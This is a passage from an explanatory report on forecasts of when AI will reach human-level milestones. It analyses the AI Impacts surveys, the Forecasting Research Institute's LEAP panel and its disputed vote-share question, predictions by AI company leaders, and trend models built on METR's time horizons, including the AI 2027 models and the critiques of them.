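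Neither the mean nor the median is clearly correct. The mean is the probability one would get by picking a respondent at random and adopting their view. This makes sense if the confident minority might know something the others don't, but it gives full weight to people who are merely overconfident. The median doesn't depend on how extreme the highest and lowest answers are. Adamczewski prefers the median with very low confidence, mainly because it gives the same result whether one takes the median of the probabilities or of the years.

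Averaging the years that respondents gave doesn't produce a useful estimate. The mean time until a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence was about 1,310 years, because a few people gave enormous numbers. Another method, the geometric mean of the odds, gives more weight to extreme probabilities. It combines 0.1% and 10% into about 1%, while the ordinary mean gives 5%. But a single answer of 0% makes the combined probability 0%, and many respondents answered exactly 0% or 100%.

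A single date also hides how much the respondents disagree. When Adamczewski pooled the questions about tasks and occupations, the chance of automation by 2048 was below 1% in a quarter of the individual curves and above 60% in another quarter. For full automation of labour by 2080 or 2100, many answers cluster near 0% and many others near 100%, so a figure in the middle describes almost nobody's opinion. Readers can miss this disagreement because earlier charts showed a narrow band around the average. That band shows how precisely the survey measured the average, so in a large survey it would be narrow even if respondents disagreed widely.

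### The same date in four wordings

Adamczewski also tabulated the raw answers from 2023, without any curve-fitting, so readers can compare the median respondent's view of one date, 2043, under each version of the question.

| Milestone | What respondents supplied | Chance within 20 years | Years until a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | Years for given probabilities | 50% | 20 |
| All tasks | Probabilities for given years | 30% | 40 |
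| All occupations | Years for given probabilities | Below 10% | 70 |
| All occupations | Probabilities for given years | 2% | More than 50 |

AI Impacts assigned the question wordings at random, so the four groups should have similar beliefs. Yet their estimates of the chance of a milestone by 2043 range from 2% to 50%.

People asked for probabilities consistently give later forecasts than people asked for years. Sarma and colleagues estimate that such changes in wording shift forecasts by 10 to 15 years when the definition stays the same, and in the raw medians for all tasks the gap is 20 years. The gap also appears for narrower milestones, such as machines being able to replace retail salespeople. The median respondent asked for the chance of this by 2043 said 50%, but about 85% of those asked for the year when the chance would reach 50% named 2043 or earlier.

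One likely reason is that asking for a year presupposes that the milestone will arrive. Respondents who doubt this have to write a very large number, which feels odd, so they may give a moderately late year instead. When asked for a probability, they can write 0%, as at least half of respondents did for full automation of labour within ten years.

The gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations is harder to excuse. If an occupation consists of tasks, machines that can do every task can also do every occupation, so full automation of labour should come no later than high-level machine intelligence. In the 2023 averages, it came 69 years later. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025), the paper on that survey, acknowledges that achieving one milestone seems to mean that the other has happened or is close. In the latest survey the gap was still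 56 years, and according to Portfolio the researchers don't know why it is so large.

The questions differ in more than their definitions. As *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* explains, the 774 people asked about all occupations first estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also named an existing occupation that would be among the last to be automated. They therefore had a very difficult case in mind when they reached the main question, while people asked about "every task" had no such list. Unpacking the question this way would make a later date seem more probable.

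The word "task" may also suggest something short and self-contained, such as translating a page, and "occupation" something that takes years of judgement and responsibility. Only the task questions told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. That assumption excludes wars and economic collapse, so it should make the predicted date earlier, but probably not by 69 years unless respondents thought such disasters very likely.

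Someone with a settled belief about when machines will outperform people would give roughly the same date under all four wordings. Many respondents probably formed an opinion only when they saw the question. The survey takes about 15 minutes, and only 10% said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Adamczewski notes that a purist might call expert opinion on this subject "undefined or unstable" instead of saying that the experts disagree. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a 2025 defence of the survey's methods, Grace lists the inconsistency between wordings among the survey's most serious limitations. She adds that the forecasts vary so widely that individual experts must be fairly inaccurate on average, although the group as a whole could still be right.

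Adamczewski proposes treating tasks and occupations as two versions of one question and pooling the answers. Using medians instead of means, this gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He argues that separate results let readers pick the one they like, and he has some evidence. Of twenty works citing the 2023 survey, seven gave a date for either milestone, and six of those gave only the earlier one, for tasks. Pooling prevents this, but it produces a date of 2073 that neither wording supports. A range from the 2040s to the next century is less convenient but closer to what the respondents said.

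Changes between surveys are more reliable than the dates themselves, because bias from the wording should affect each survey in much the same way. The forecast dates for both milestones have moved earlier since 2022. But between 2016 and 2022, the date for occupations moved 26 years later while the date for tasks barely changed, so some of the movement may be noise.

### Who becomes an expert, and who replies

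People who expect little from AI seldom make a career of it, so researchers' forecasts could be too early. This effect varies across the field. Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, an influential survey from 2012 and 2013, had 170 respondents, of whom 72 had attended a conference on AGI and only 29 were among the hundred most cited authors in AI. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points this out and adds that the AGI group was the most willing to reply. AI Impacts largely avoids that problem by inviting conference authors in general, most of whom work on narrower topics, but its respondents are still people who chose to enter AI research.

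Researchers who reply to a survey may differ from those who don't. A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) objected that researchers unconcerned about AI's risks may not have opened the survey and would have answered differently. If they also expect slower progress, the published dates are too early. For example, if the 10% who replied gave a milestone a 45% chance of being reached by 2040 and the other 90% would have said 25%, the average for everyone invited would be 27%.

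AI Impacts has tried to prevent this. It pays respondents, typically $50 each, sends many reminders and describes the subject only as "the future of AI progress". About 95% of the people who answered any question in 2023 reached the end, so few quit after seeing what the survey was about. Enthusiasm among safety researchers probably didn't change the result much either. If all of the 10% with a particular interest in the subject gave the milestone a 60% chance by 2040 and everyone else gave it 35%, removing the enthusiasts would lower the average only from 37.5% to 35%.

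In 2023 AI Impacts also looked up the backgrounds of many people who hadn't replied. People with a first degree from Asia were 84% as likely as the average invitee to respond, and those who responded expected high-level machine intelligence earlier. Correcting for this would make the survey's forecast earlier. But AI Impacts couldn't look up unexpressed opinions about AI, so this check can't show whether those opinions affected who replied. Bias from non-response has probably become more serious as the response rate has fallen from 21% to 10%.

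Staff at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented too, since these companies publish less and less at the conferences AI Impacts uses. These staff see new systems months before anyone else, so under-representing them could make the survey's forecast dates too late. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), 17 of the 25 researchers interviewed expected companies or governments to increasingly keep systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use, so the gap in access between these staff and other researchers may widen.

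But company staff also have a financial reason to believe in early dates, because their shares are worth more if AI is about to transform the economy. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports on an interview series in which Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind encouraged viewers to be suspicious because the company pays her. An academic whose approach has lost out to language models has the opposite temptation, to think that language models will soon stall. Neither has much to gain from exaggerating in an anonymous survey, but people can also come to believe sincerely what suits them. Incentives can't explain all the disagreement, since Sarma and colleagues observe that people in the same organisation, with similar training and the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

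Being able to build AI systems doesn't make someone good at forecasting their progress. A researcher who knows why a model fails at some task has useful evidence about the next year, but when all work will be automated also depends on investment, robotics and how often hard problems are solved unexpectedly. Inexperience at forecasting could make researchers' predicted dates too early or too late, though the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* finds that the median expert on its panel has underestimated progress on benchmarks.

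The biases that AI Impacts has been able to measure are all much smaller than the 69-year gap between forecasts about tasks and forecasts about occupations. It therefore makes sense to consider the question wording before the sample when judging whether these researchers favour short timelines.

For all tasks, the 2023 survey implies a probability of just under 20% by the end of 2030 and about 37% by the end of 2040, interpolated between 20% in 2031 and 50% in 2047. The December 2024 median of 2042 would raise the 2040 figure to roughly 45%, if the probability rises evenly from zero at the time of the survey. For all occupations, the 2023 answers imply only about 5% by 2030 and 12% by 2040, interpolated between zero in 2023 and 20% in 2051.

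## The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is Philip Tetlock, set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) to question the same people every month and reward those who forecast accurately. The institute started the panel in June 2025 and plans to run it for at least three years. AI Impacts, by contrast, draws a new sample of researchers for each survey and pays them the same regardless of accuracy.

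### Members, pay and scoring

The panel had 339 experts when Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) published its first results in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. The experts are computer scientists who study AI, economists, employees of AI companies and policy researchers. The institute looked for people policymakers would be likely to consult, such as highly cited scientists and staff who had worked on leading models. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes, compared with about 15 minutes for the AI Impacts survey.

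Most of the experts on the institute's lists didn't take part. The lists included 1,640 people from industry, of whom 57 completed a survey, and 881 from policy, of whom 96 did. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to match the experts they had set out to survey, which left their main findings unchanged. As with AI Impacts, weighting can't correct for the missing opinions of experts who didn't take part.

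Most of the questions have answers that can be looked up later, and the institute tells members in advance how it will decide them. It scores their forecasts with a proper scoring rule, which gives people the best expected score when they report what they believe. The Brier score, for instance, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who thinks an event has a 70% chance and says so has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21. Exaggerating to 100% would raise it to 0.30.

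This works only for questions that somebody can settle. Nobody can pay a panellist in 2026 for being right about 2050, so the institute also asks about the near future and plans to examine whether the most accurate near-term forecasters have different views of the long run. Broad questions about how advanced AI has become are also hard to score because people may disagree about the answer even afterwards. The institute's solution to that problem caused a dispute over one of its most quoted results.

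### Three scenarios for 2030

In its first survey, the institute described three levels that AI might reach by the end of 2030. Each level describes what AI can do as cheaply and reliably as a person, whether or not anyone uses it. The table is based on *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, in which Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists about the same scenarios.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
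|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Literature reviews as good as a capable PhD student's | Automated laboratories make rapid advances in areas such as solar cells | Years of research take months or days |
| Software | Half of the freelance jobs that take an experienced person a day | Almost all freelance jobs that take up to five days | Better than every freelance engineer |
| Writing | Respectable short stories | Novels that a publisher could release after normal editing | Books that could win a Pulitzer Prize |
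| Robots | Unload a dishwasher in some homes | Do the dishes as quickly as people | Help in any home or factory in the world |

Murphy and colleagues reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world would most closely resemble the rapid scenario and a 28% chance for the slow one. That leaves 49% for the moderate scenario.

Yarrow Bouchard, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that even the slow scenario assumes a great deal of progress. Commenting on a post by titotal, another forum writer, Bouchard compared the scenario's household robots with other forecasts. The median forecast on the platform Metaculus for a reliable general household robot was mid-2032, and a Morgan Stanley analyst known for his optimism about robots expected one in about 2035. Bouchard put the chance of AI reaching the slow scenario by the end of 2030 at well under 0.1%, and suspected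 that offering it as the lowest option had made the experts' answers too high. Murphy and colleagues, by contrast, saw the same scenario as a plateau "at close-to-current levels".

The comparison with Metaculus is a little unfair, because robots in the slow scenario may be slower than people and need occasional help. The experts also had to pick the scenario that matched best, so they could choose "slow" for a world with less progress than it describes. But the experiments with lists of diagnoses suggest that a fourth, lower option would have taken some probability from the other three. Each scenario also combines progress in software with progress in robotics. An expert who expects AI to outperform every programmer by 2030, while robots still have trouble washing dishes, might choose "moderate", even though such software could be transformative on its own.

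### A share of votes reported as a probability

Bouchard also noticed that the experts had forecast vote shares, not probabilities. The institute had asked them what percentage of panellists would say at the end of 2030 that each scenario best matched the general level of AI progress. The 23% was therefore an expected share of votes, which can be very different from the chance of winning. For example, a candidate whom everyone expects to get 40% of the vote in a two-person race will almost certainly lose.

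As titotal pointed out, the institute asked what share of the panel would choose the "rapid" scenario, rather than how likely rapid progress is or how likely the panel is to choose "rapid" more often than any other scenario. The report's main text presented the answers as the probability of rapid progress, and a footnote presented them as the probability that panellists would choose "rapid".

Even someone who reasons perfectly will give different answers to these questions. In titotal's example, an expert thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. If it happens, the expert gives the panel a 90% chance of choosing "rapid", and if it doesn't, a 20% chance of choosing "rapid" by mistake. The probability that the panel chooses "rapid" is then:

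0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 = 0.207 + 0.154 ≈ 36%

The true belief of 23% has become 36% because the panel is much more likely to face a world without rapid progress, where it can raise a false alarm, than one with rapid progress, which it can miss. Even if the panel didn't lean towards "rapid" and had the same 10% chance of error in either direction, the result would still be 28%.

The best answer about the share of votes also depends on the scoring. The institute penalised squared error, so the expert's best answer was the average of the possible shares, weighted by their probabilities, which is about 35% in titotal's example. If the institute had penalised absolute error, the best answer would have been the median share, about 20%.

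The same arithmetic can be used to work back from an expert's answer to their belief. Suppose an expert answered 23% and meant the probability that the panel chooses "rapid". If the expert allowed for a 10% chance of error either way, the expert's actual belief was (0.23 − 0.10)/0.80, or 16%. With the error rates in titotal's example, it was (0.23 − 0.20)/0.70, or about 4%.

Many experts probably did none of this. The question was three and a half pages long, and the end didn't restate what they were supposed to estimate. One superforecaster admitted misreading it, and titotal reasoned that if the report had confused the questions, respondents had probably done so too. The original description was right for anyone who gave their own probability of rapid progress, but the figure can't be corrected because nobody knows how many did that.

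The institute's team defended the question by arguing that people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true. A direct question would then be impossible to score, but the institute can always count votes. Ezra Karger, a member of the team, added that someone who would stubbornly call any outcome "rapid" could still accurately forecast what everyone else will say. He also thought the criticism did not greatly affect the report, since several pieces of evidence supported each of its five main findings.

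On this last point titotal largely agreed, but noted that only a few of the 18 questions were about AI progress in general. A single number also can't show what an expert believes about AI. An expert may say 50% because they think rapid progress is as likely as not and expect the panel to recognise it, or because they expect the panel to choose at random whatever happens. titotal would ask directly for the probability of each scenario, then add a question about the panel's vote that the institute can score. This would take only a little more of the experts' time and would answer the question most readers care about.

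The institute corrected its report in late 2025. In the new version, the average expert thinks that 23% of panellists will say AI most closely matches the rapid scenario. The new wording is accurate, but it no longer gives a probability of rapid progress.

The uncertainty affects other results because the institute has since used the scenarios as conditions in further surveys. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert puts the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if progress to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Calculating the overall risk requires the probability of each scenario. Raising the probability of rapid progress from 4% to 23%, and lowering that of slow progress by the same amount, adds 1.5 percentage points to the risk.

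### The same scenarios put to economists

Karger and colleagues changed the wording for their study of how AI will affect the American economy, which ran from October 2025 to February 2026. They asked for the probability that a panel of experts would choose each scenario most often at the end of 2030, and told respondents to allow for disagreement among those experts as well as uncertainty about AI. The answers are therefore probabilities, but still of what a panel would choose. The table gives the averages, with the superforecasters' figure for "moderate" calculated as the remainder.

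| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 39% | 47% | 14% |
| Superforecasters | 45% | 42% | 13% |
| General public | 41% | 41% | 18% |

The new wording could explain much of the gap between the economists' 14% and the 23% from LEAP's experts, since a scenario can get a fair share of the votes with little chance of getting the most. If opinion in 2030 were certain to split 28%, 49% and 23%, the chance that "rapid" would be the most common choice would be zero. The economists may therefore expect no less of AI than LEAP's experts do. Murphy and colleagues also found only small differences between the economists on their panel and its other experts.

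Allowing for mistakes by the panel lowers the figure further. With a 5% chance of error in each direction, an answer of 14% corresponds to a true belief of 10%. The two results aren't independent, because the economists saw LEAP's preliminary averages, including about 22% for "rapid", before they answered.

Most of the economists also didn't expect very capable AI to transform the economy. If the rapid scenario came true, the median economist expected American GDP to grow by 3.3% a year from 2025 to 2029 and 3.5% a year in the late 2040s. The median unconditional forecast was 2.5% for both periods. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree about the long-run economy mainly because they disagree about how highly capable AI would affect it, and less because of differences over how soon such AI will exist.

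LEAP's members gave bolder forecasts when the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed them in June and July 2026. In *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expects advanced economies to grow by 5% in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, and gives a one-in-ten chance of at least 10%. If transformative AI means growth at several times the usual rate, most of these experts would think it unlikely even if the rapid scenario came true. Someone can therefore expect AGI early and still have a long timeline for a transformed economy.

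### When the panel expects AGI

In its eighth survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the panel gave dates for AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do this on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

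The institute asked how likely it is that more than half of the panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and in what year this will happen if it does. The median expert gave an 80% chance and a median year of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The institute's headline announced "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050", which sounds like a 50% chance by then. But the dates assume that agreement comes before 2100, so each probability has to be multiplied by the chance that it does:

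chance by a given year = 0.80 × chance by that year if it happens before 2100

| By | If it happens before 2100 | Without the condition |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The unconditional probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%. This is halfway between the conditional values for 2050 and 2065, so linear interpolation puts the unconditional median near 2058. Forgetting the condition makes the median about eight years too early. With a cut-off of 2050, it also makes short and long timelines look equally likely, when the panel's figures imply odds of three to two in favour of long ones.

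This conversion is only illustrative, because the 80% and the dates are separate medians and may come from different people. Suppose three experts give AGI a 50%, 80% and 95% chance of arriving before 2100. If it does, they give it a 60%, 30% and 50% chance of arriving by 2050. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But multiplying each expert's two answers gives probabilities for 2050 of 30%, 24% and 47.5%, with a median of 30%. To find the panel's true median, the institute would have to multiply each person's answers before taking the median.

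The panel's date for AGI could also be later than the date its members expect AI to reach the required ability, because the forecast is for when people will agree that AGI exists. A system that a company keeps for its own use wouldn't count, however capable it was, because it isn't commercially available. In the survey that followed, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

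The eighth survey also had a question closer to Karnofsky's idea of transformative AI. It used the Technological Richter Scale, on which Nate Silver ranks technologies by their effect on society. On average, experts gave a 24% chance that AI's impact by 2040 would be comparable to that of a "technology of the millennium", such as agriculture, and an 11% chance that it would be comparable to the rise of humans. These add up to a 35% chance of an impact at least as large as agriculture's, and the superforecasters' answers add up to just under 32%.

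The 35% is well above the roughly 22% that the panel's dates imply for AGI by 2040. Experts may think AI can change the world before it meets such a strict definition of AGI. Part of the gap could also arise because the institute averaged the answers about impact but took medians for AGI. In the AI Impacts data, means were higher than medians for early dates.

### How accurate the forecasts have been

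Nobody can yet score the panel's AGI forecasts, but many experts and superforecasters have made shorter-term forecasts about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored predictions that 169 people made in 2022 about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. On the 38 questions with answers by mid-2025, superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall.

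AI reached gold-level performance at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, which both groups had thought very unlikely. Superforecasters had given it a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%, so the result favours the experts by a factor of nearly four. The Forecasting Research Institute found that both groups had also underestimated progress on three other AI benchmarks.

LEAP's experts have made similar mistakes. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best AI would solve 14% of the hard problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that 33% was five problems out of 15. Earlier models had already solved three between them, so GPT-5.2 added only two.

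In spring 2026 the panel forecast METR's 80% time horizon, which was then 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. AI had already made about 84% of the gain the median expert expected, with more than seven months left. The median expert's forecast would prove right only if progress nearly stopped for the rest of the year.

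Superforecasters may also be losing their advantage in forecasting itself. In early 2026, the institute asked them when AI would match their results. Good Judgment, which maintains the list of superforecasters and has a commercial interest in the matter, complained in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that the institute's summary left out the nuance of the full results. But an analysis by the institute in July suggested that AI systems had matched superforecasters on an evolving set of questions, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

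Whether these errors mean the panel's dates for AGI are too late depends on why its members chose those dates. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores than people who expected it later. But the article points out that someone can expect scores to rise quickly and still have a long timeline if they think benchmarks are a poor measure of progress towards human-level AI. High scores give such a person little reason to shorten their timeline.

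Experts who chose a late date because they expected slow progress on benchmarks have a reason to move it earlier, but how much earlier is less obvious. Suppose an expert in 2026 has a median of 2050 for AGI and learns that a benchmark result came five years sooner than they expected. If they move their median by the same five years, it becomes 2045, which is still a long timeline by most definitions. If they instead conclude that all progress towards AGI is 1.5 times as fast as they had thought, the remaining 24 years become 16, and the median moves to 2042.

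The accuracy record also consists mostly of benchmark forecasts so far, because benchmark results arrive long before most evidence about AI's effects. In the first surveys, the median expert predicted that Americans would use generative AI in 18% of their working hours by 2030, up from about 4% in late 2024, and that AI would consume 7% of the country's electricity. Those forecasts will be a better test of whether the experts underestimate AI's effect on the world.

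Members have revised their views a little. Among those who took both the first and eighth surveys, the average impact experts expected by 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06 on Silver's ten-point scale, and the average for superforecasters rose from 7.50 to 7.89. About three quarters of participants stayed within one point of their earlier answer.

### Predictions by the heads of AI companies

Murphy and colleagues contrasted their experts with the leaders of AI companies, whom they summarized as predicting human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. The leaders differed in which milestone they predicted and how confident they were.

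| Who | When | Prediction | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, xAI | December 2024 | It is increasingly likely that AI will surpass any single human by the end of 2025, and perhaps all humans by 2027 or 2028 | First date missed, second open |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | January 2025 | AGI will probably arrive during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029 | Open |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | January 2025 | AI better than almost all humans at almost all things, most likely in 2026 or 2027 | Open |
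| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | August 2025 | AI with all human cognitive abilities, perhaps in five to ten years | Open |

In spring 2026, the panel's experts still expected AGI to be decades away, which supports counting Musk's first date as a miss. Musk had hedged his claim, so one miss doesn't prove that his reasoning was bad. Amodei's failed prediction about AI-written code had a firmer deadline. The other dates in the table are still in the future, so we can't yet use them to judge whether the leaders are better forecasters than the panel.

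Even the most cautious of these predictions, Hassabis's, is much earlier than the panel expects. His range ends in 2035, and interpolating the panel's figures gives only about a 14% chance of AGI by then. He and the panel defined AGI differently, but his definition doesn't look much easier to meet.

The leaders' failed predictions were too early, while the experts' failed forecasts of benchmark scores were too late. Both errors could have the same cause. If scores rise faster than AI's usefulness in real work, people can underestimate future scores and still expect practical results too soon. In that case, the experts' errors on benchmarks are a weak reason to move their AGI dates. The acceleration that METR reported at Anthropic in November 2026 is a stronger reason because it concerns AI research itself, and the panel gave its dates six months before METR published the finding.

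The panel's answers imply about a 6% probability of AGI, as judged by its own members, by the end of 2030 and about 22% by the end of 2040. The 2030 figure is interpolated between zero in 2026 and 20% in 2039, and the 2040 figure between 20% in 2039 and 40% in 2050.

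## Extending trends to a threshold: METR's time horizons and the AI Futures models

LEAP's members don't have to show how they arrive at a date, but a forecaster who builds a trend model does. The forecaster measures how fast something has been growing, chooses the level that counts as the milestone, and extends the growth to that level. Other people can check the measurement, but the choice of level and the assumption about future growth are judgements, so two people can start from the same data and forecast dates many years apart.

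### METR's time horizon

Most of these models rely on METR's time horizon, which measures an AI system's ability in human working time. METR gives the system software tasks and records how long skilled people took to do the same tasks. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that each system attempts each task about eight times, and that METR then fits a curve predicting the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which this curve predicts a 50% chance of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which METR updates as it tests new systems, also gives 80% horizons, which are much shorter. For the Mythos preview, the 50% horizon was at least 16 hours and the 80% horizon was about three hours.

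Between 2019 and 2025, the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months. In January 2026, METR added longer tasks, removed some flawed ones, and estimated that the horizon had been doubling every 89 days since 2024. By May, it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR can find the length at which a system starts to fail only if it has enough tasks that the system fails, and it had few that take people longer than 16 hours.

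Forecasters who extend this trend disagree about how long a time horizon AI would need to take over coding. In April 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimate for the required 80% horizon was one year of work, or about 2,000 hours. A few months earlier, Lifland's was 125 years. The table shows how long it would take to reach these horizons if the doubling time stayed constant.

| Starting point | Threshold | Doublings | At 89 days each | At seven months each |
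|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours (50% horizon) | 1 working year | 7.0 | 1.7 years | 4.1 years |
| 3.1 hours (80% horizon) | 1 working year | 9.3 | 2.3 years | 5.4 years |
| 3.1 hours (80% horizon) | 125 working years | 16.3 | 4.0 years | 9.5 years |

Someone could accept all of METR's measurements and still expect a wait of less than two years or more than nine. Lifland doesn't expect the longest wait in the table, because he thinks the doublings will get faster.

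The doublings may not be equally difficult, either. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) re-estimated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises in proportion to the logarithm of the time a task takes people. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The leading systems passed through the easy range in about 2023 and 2024, so part of the acceleration measured in those years may come from the tasks. But the horizon kept growing quickly after that, which the easy range can't explain.

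METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the earlier tasks, and some abilities are still growing exponentially. But paying people to spend months on a test would be expensive, so the human times for the longest tasks are estimates, which adds a new source of error.

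### The models published with AI 2027

The AI Futures Project published two models with its scenario in April 2025. Both forecast when a superhuman coder would arrive, meaning an AI system that can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. One model extended the trend in METR's 80% time horizon to a threshold, which Lifland set at ten years and his colleague Nikola Jurkovic at six weeks. The other started from the date when AI would match the best human score on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, and added the forecasters' guesses of how much longer AI would take to handle real engineering work.

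Lifland gave 45% of the weight to the possibility that the time horizon grows faster than exponentially. In that case, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T months, then n doublings take:

T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

In the central case, T was 4.5 months. Getting from the starting horizon of 15 minutes to ten working years requires a little over 16 doublings, which take 73 months at a constant pace and 37 months with this formula. By itself, the formula fits infinitely many doublings into 45 months, so the time horizon becomes infinite at that point. The model's forecast was shorter still because it also included an assumption that AI would speed up AI research.

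In June 2025 titotal, a computational physicist, published a long critique. One objection was that the 45 months don't depend on the starting horizon, so AI that could only do nanosecond-long tasks would reach an infinite horizon on the same day as AI that could do 15-minute tasks. Lifland and his colleagues answered in December, in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because they think doublings get easier as AI gets more capable, not simply as time passes. That makes the curve consistent, but it doesn't show that each doubling takes 10% less time. Lifland later checked this figure mainly against his own experience of how a four-month coding project differs from a one-month one, which he calls weak evidence.

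titotal also ran the model backwards to see whether it matched the past. It implied that AI research in 2022 had gone at about 0.6 times the speed it would have had without AI, even though researchers can always choose not to use AI. The authors traced this to a bug. The model started with AI speeding up research by a factor of 1.1 and, with Lifland's parameters, ended with a factor of 8.5. For the halfway point, the code took the geometric mean of these two numbers, which is 3.06. Lifland had meant to take the geometric mean of the gains, 0.1 and 7.5, and then add 1, which gives 1.87. The bug had made AI research far too fast in the middle of the forecast and too slow in the past.

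Fixing the bug moved the median about nine months later. The authors then corrected the other problems that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, had found, and a few they had found themselves. With Lifland's parameters, the time-horizon model's median moved from August 2027 to November 2029, nearly doubling the predicted wait. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%, so the model no longer made arrival by then more likely than not. The authors point out that 30% is still substantial, and it is enough to make 2027 plausible.

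### Whether the curve bends upwards

Removing the bugs doesn't settle which curve to use. titotal fitted two curves to METR's data, each with three adjustable numbers, and both matched the past almost equally well. One gave an infinite time horizon by 2030, while the other gave a horizon of a few months. The forecasters agreed that many curves fit the data. Anyone who prefers the steeper curve therefore needs a reason other than how well it fits.

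The authors give two reasons to expect time horizons to grow faster than exponentially. METR defines a task's length by how long people take, so AI that is better than people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon. A horizon that doubles at a steady pace never becomes infinite, so growth must speed up at some point if people ever build such AI. They also think that very long tasks mostly require the same few skills, such as planning and noticing one's mistakes. Once AI has these skills, doubling the horizon from 1,000 to 2,000 years should take less progress than doubling it from one minute to two. *Response to titotal's critique* says they should have given faster-than-exponential growth a probability above 45%.

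A physicist commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement of its next model found the argument about infinity unconvincing. The physicist pointed out that chess engines are far better than any grandmaster, but nobody concludes that they can solve infinitely long puzzles. An engineer does perhaps ten years of actual programming in a career, so an AI with a ten-year horizon would already be superhuman, and an ordinary exponential trend can reach that horizon. The physicist suspected that even a one-month horizon at 80% reliability might be enough. Kokotajlo replied that combining an ordinary exponential with a lower threshold was reasonable, and that users could set the model that way.

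The choice of growth curve and the choice of threshold can largely cancel out. A forecaster who expects steady doubling and a threshold of one month may get an earlier date than one who expects accelerating growth and a threshold of 125 years. A forecaster can therefore reject accelerating growth and still have a short timeline, but only by assuming that AI needs less ability to replace programmers than the 125-year threshold implies.

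### From one anchor to three

The new AI Futures Model, released in December 2025, forecasts the Automated Coder, the milestone at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model simulates the growth of effective compute, which is the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms, and includes AI's contribution to AI research. The forecasters use METR's trend to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need.

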